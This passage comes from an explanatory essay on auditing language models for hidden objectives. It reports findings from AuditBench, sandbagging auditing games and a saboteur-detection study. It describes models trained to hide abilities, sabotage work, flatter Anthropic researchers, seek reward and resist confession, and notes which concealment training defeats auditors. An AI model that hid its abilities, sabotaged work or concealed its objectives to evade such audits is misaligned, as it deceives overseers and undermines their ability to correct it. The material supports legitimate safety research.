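
Without a second model to write the prompts, the investigator often ignored the first three techniques or used them badly, and it did no better than with ordinary chat. None of the tools that examined the target's internals matched the best prompting tools overall.

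How the researchers trained the target mattered at least as much as the tool. When they planted the behaviour with documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on average. When they used example conversations and the stronger training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know how a model acquired its behaviour can't know which success rate applies to her audit.

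One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the problem of altered receivers. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this in ordinary chat, because it had no reason to say where its imaginary user worked. When it had the model write users' messages, many of the users claimed to work for Anthropic. This suggested the hypothesis, which the investigator tested by comparing how the model treated researchers from different companies. It identified the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

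### The case for and against internal access

Access to weights and data can help an auditor form a hypothesis. With one version of a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in eight using an autoencoder. The weights also let an auditor switch a feature off and see whether the advice changes, which gives her causal evidence that a transcript can't provide.

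Training data helped both the human teams and an AI investigator that later attempted the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator found the reward-seeking objective in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many runs. These rates may be too high, because the developers had used the same game while building the investigator. Data search and interpretability tools were both key to winning.

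Critics of internal methods can point to their false alarms. In *AuditBench*, the change meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator. On average, the internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment, but slightly lowered it on models trained with the stronger concealment.

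Success rates from *AuditBench* don't measure false accusations, because all 56 models had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners had to distinguish two models that were hiding their abilities from three that weren't. After 160 hours of work, the team had identified one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three innocent models.

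Their probes for deception flagged a guilty model, but also raised false alarms about models whose only oddity was a harmless habit, such as overusing double negatives. When the team could also retrain the models, one correct example restored a guilty model's full performance. Some innocent models improved too, and the team still got only two of the five right. These models hid abilities rather than steering customers, but an auditor who reads an advisor's internal activity faces the same risk of false alarms. She needs to test her tools on comparable innocent advisors before she treats a reading as evidence.

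An audit went better when the sabotaging models made no special effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two that were not. A human auditor, working with an automated one, classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur, because the clearest evidence against the other two got lost among about 2,100 test conversations. The human found it by reading the most suspicious conversations instead of relying on averages.

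### Whether planted objectives are easier to find

All of these success rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, often through brief extra training, which can leave concentrated traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's word predictions before and after the extra training. Applied to a model with the 52 reward-model errors, it picked out revealing words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the errors. An objective that emerged gradually over a model's whole training might not leave such a list of words or be explained by a small set of documents.

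Planted behaviours could also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to hide their abilities, so the models could do it without reasoning about it. A model that developed the same behaviour by accident might discuss it in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because nobody has a set of models whose natural objectives are known for certain. An auditor therefore can't use the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench* to estimate how likely she is to find an objective that no one planted.
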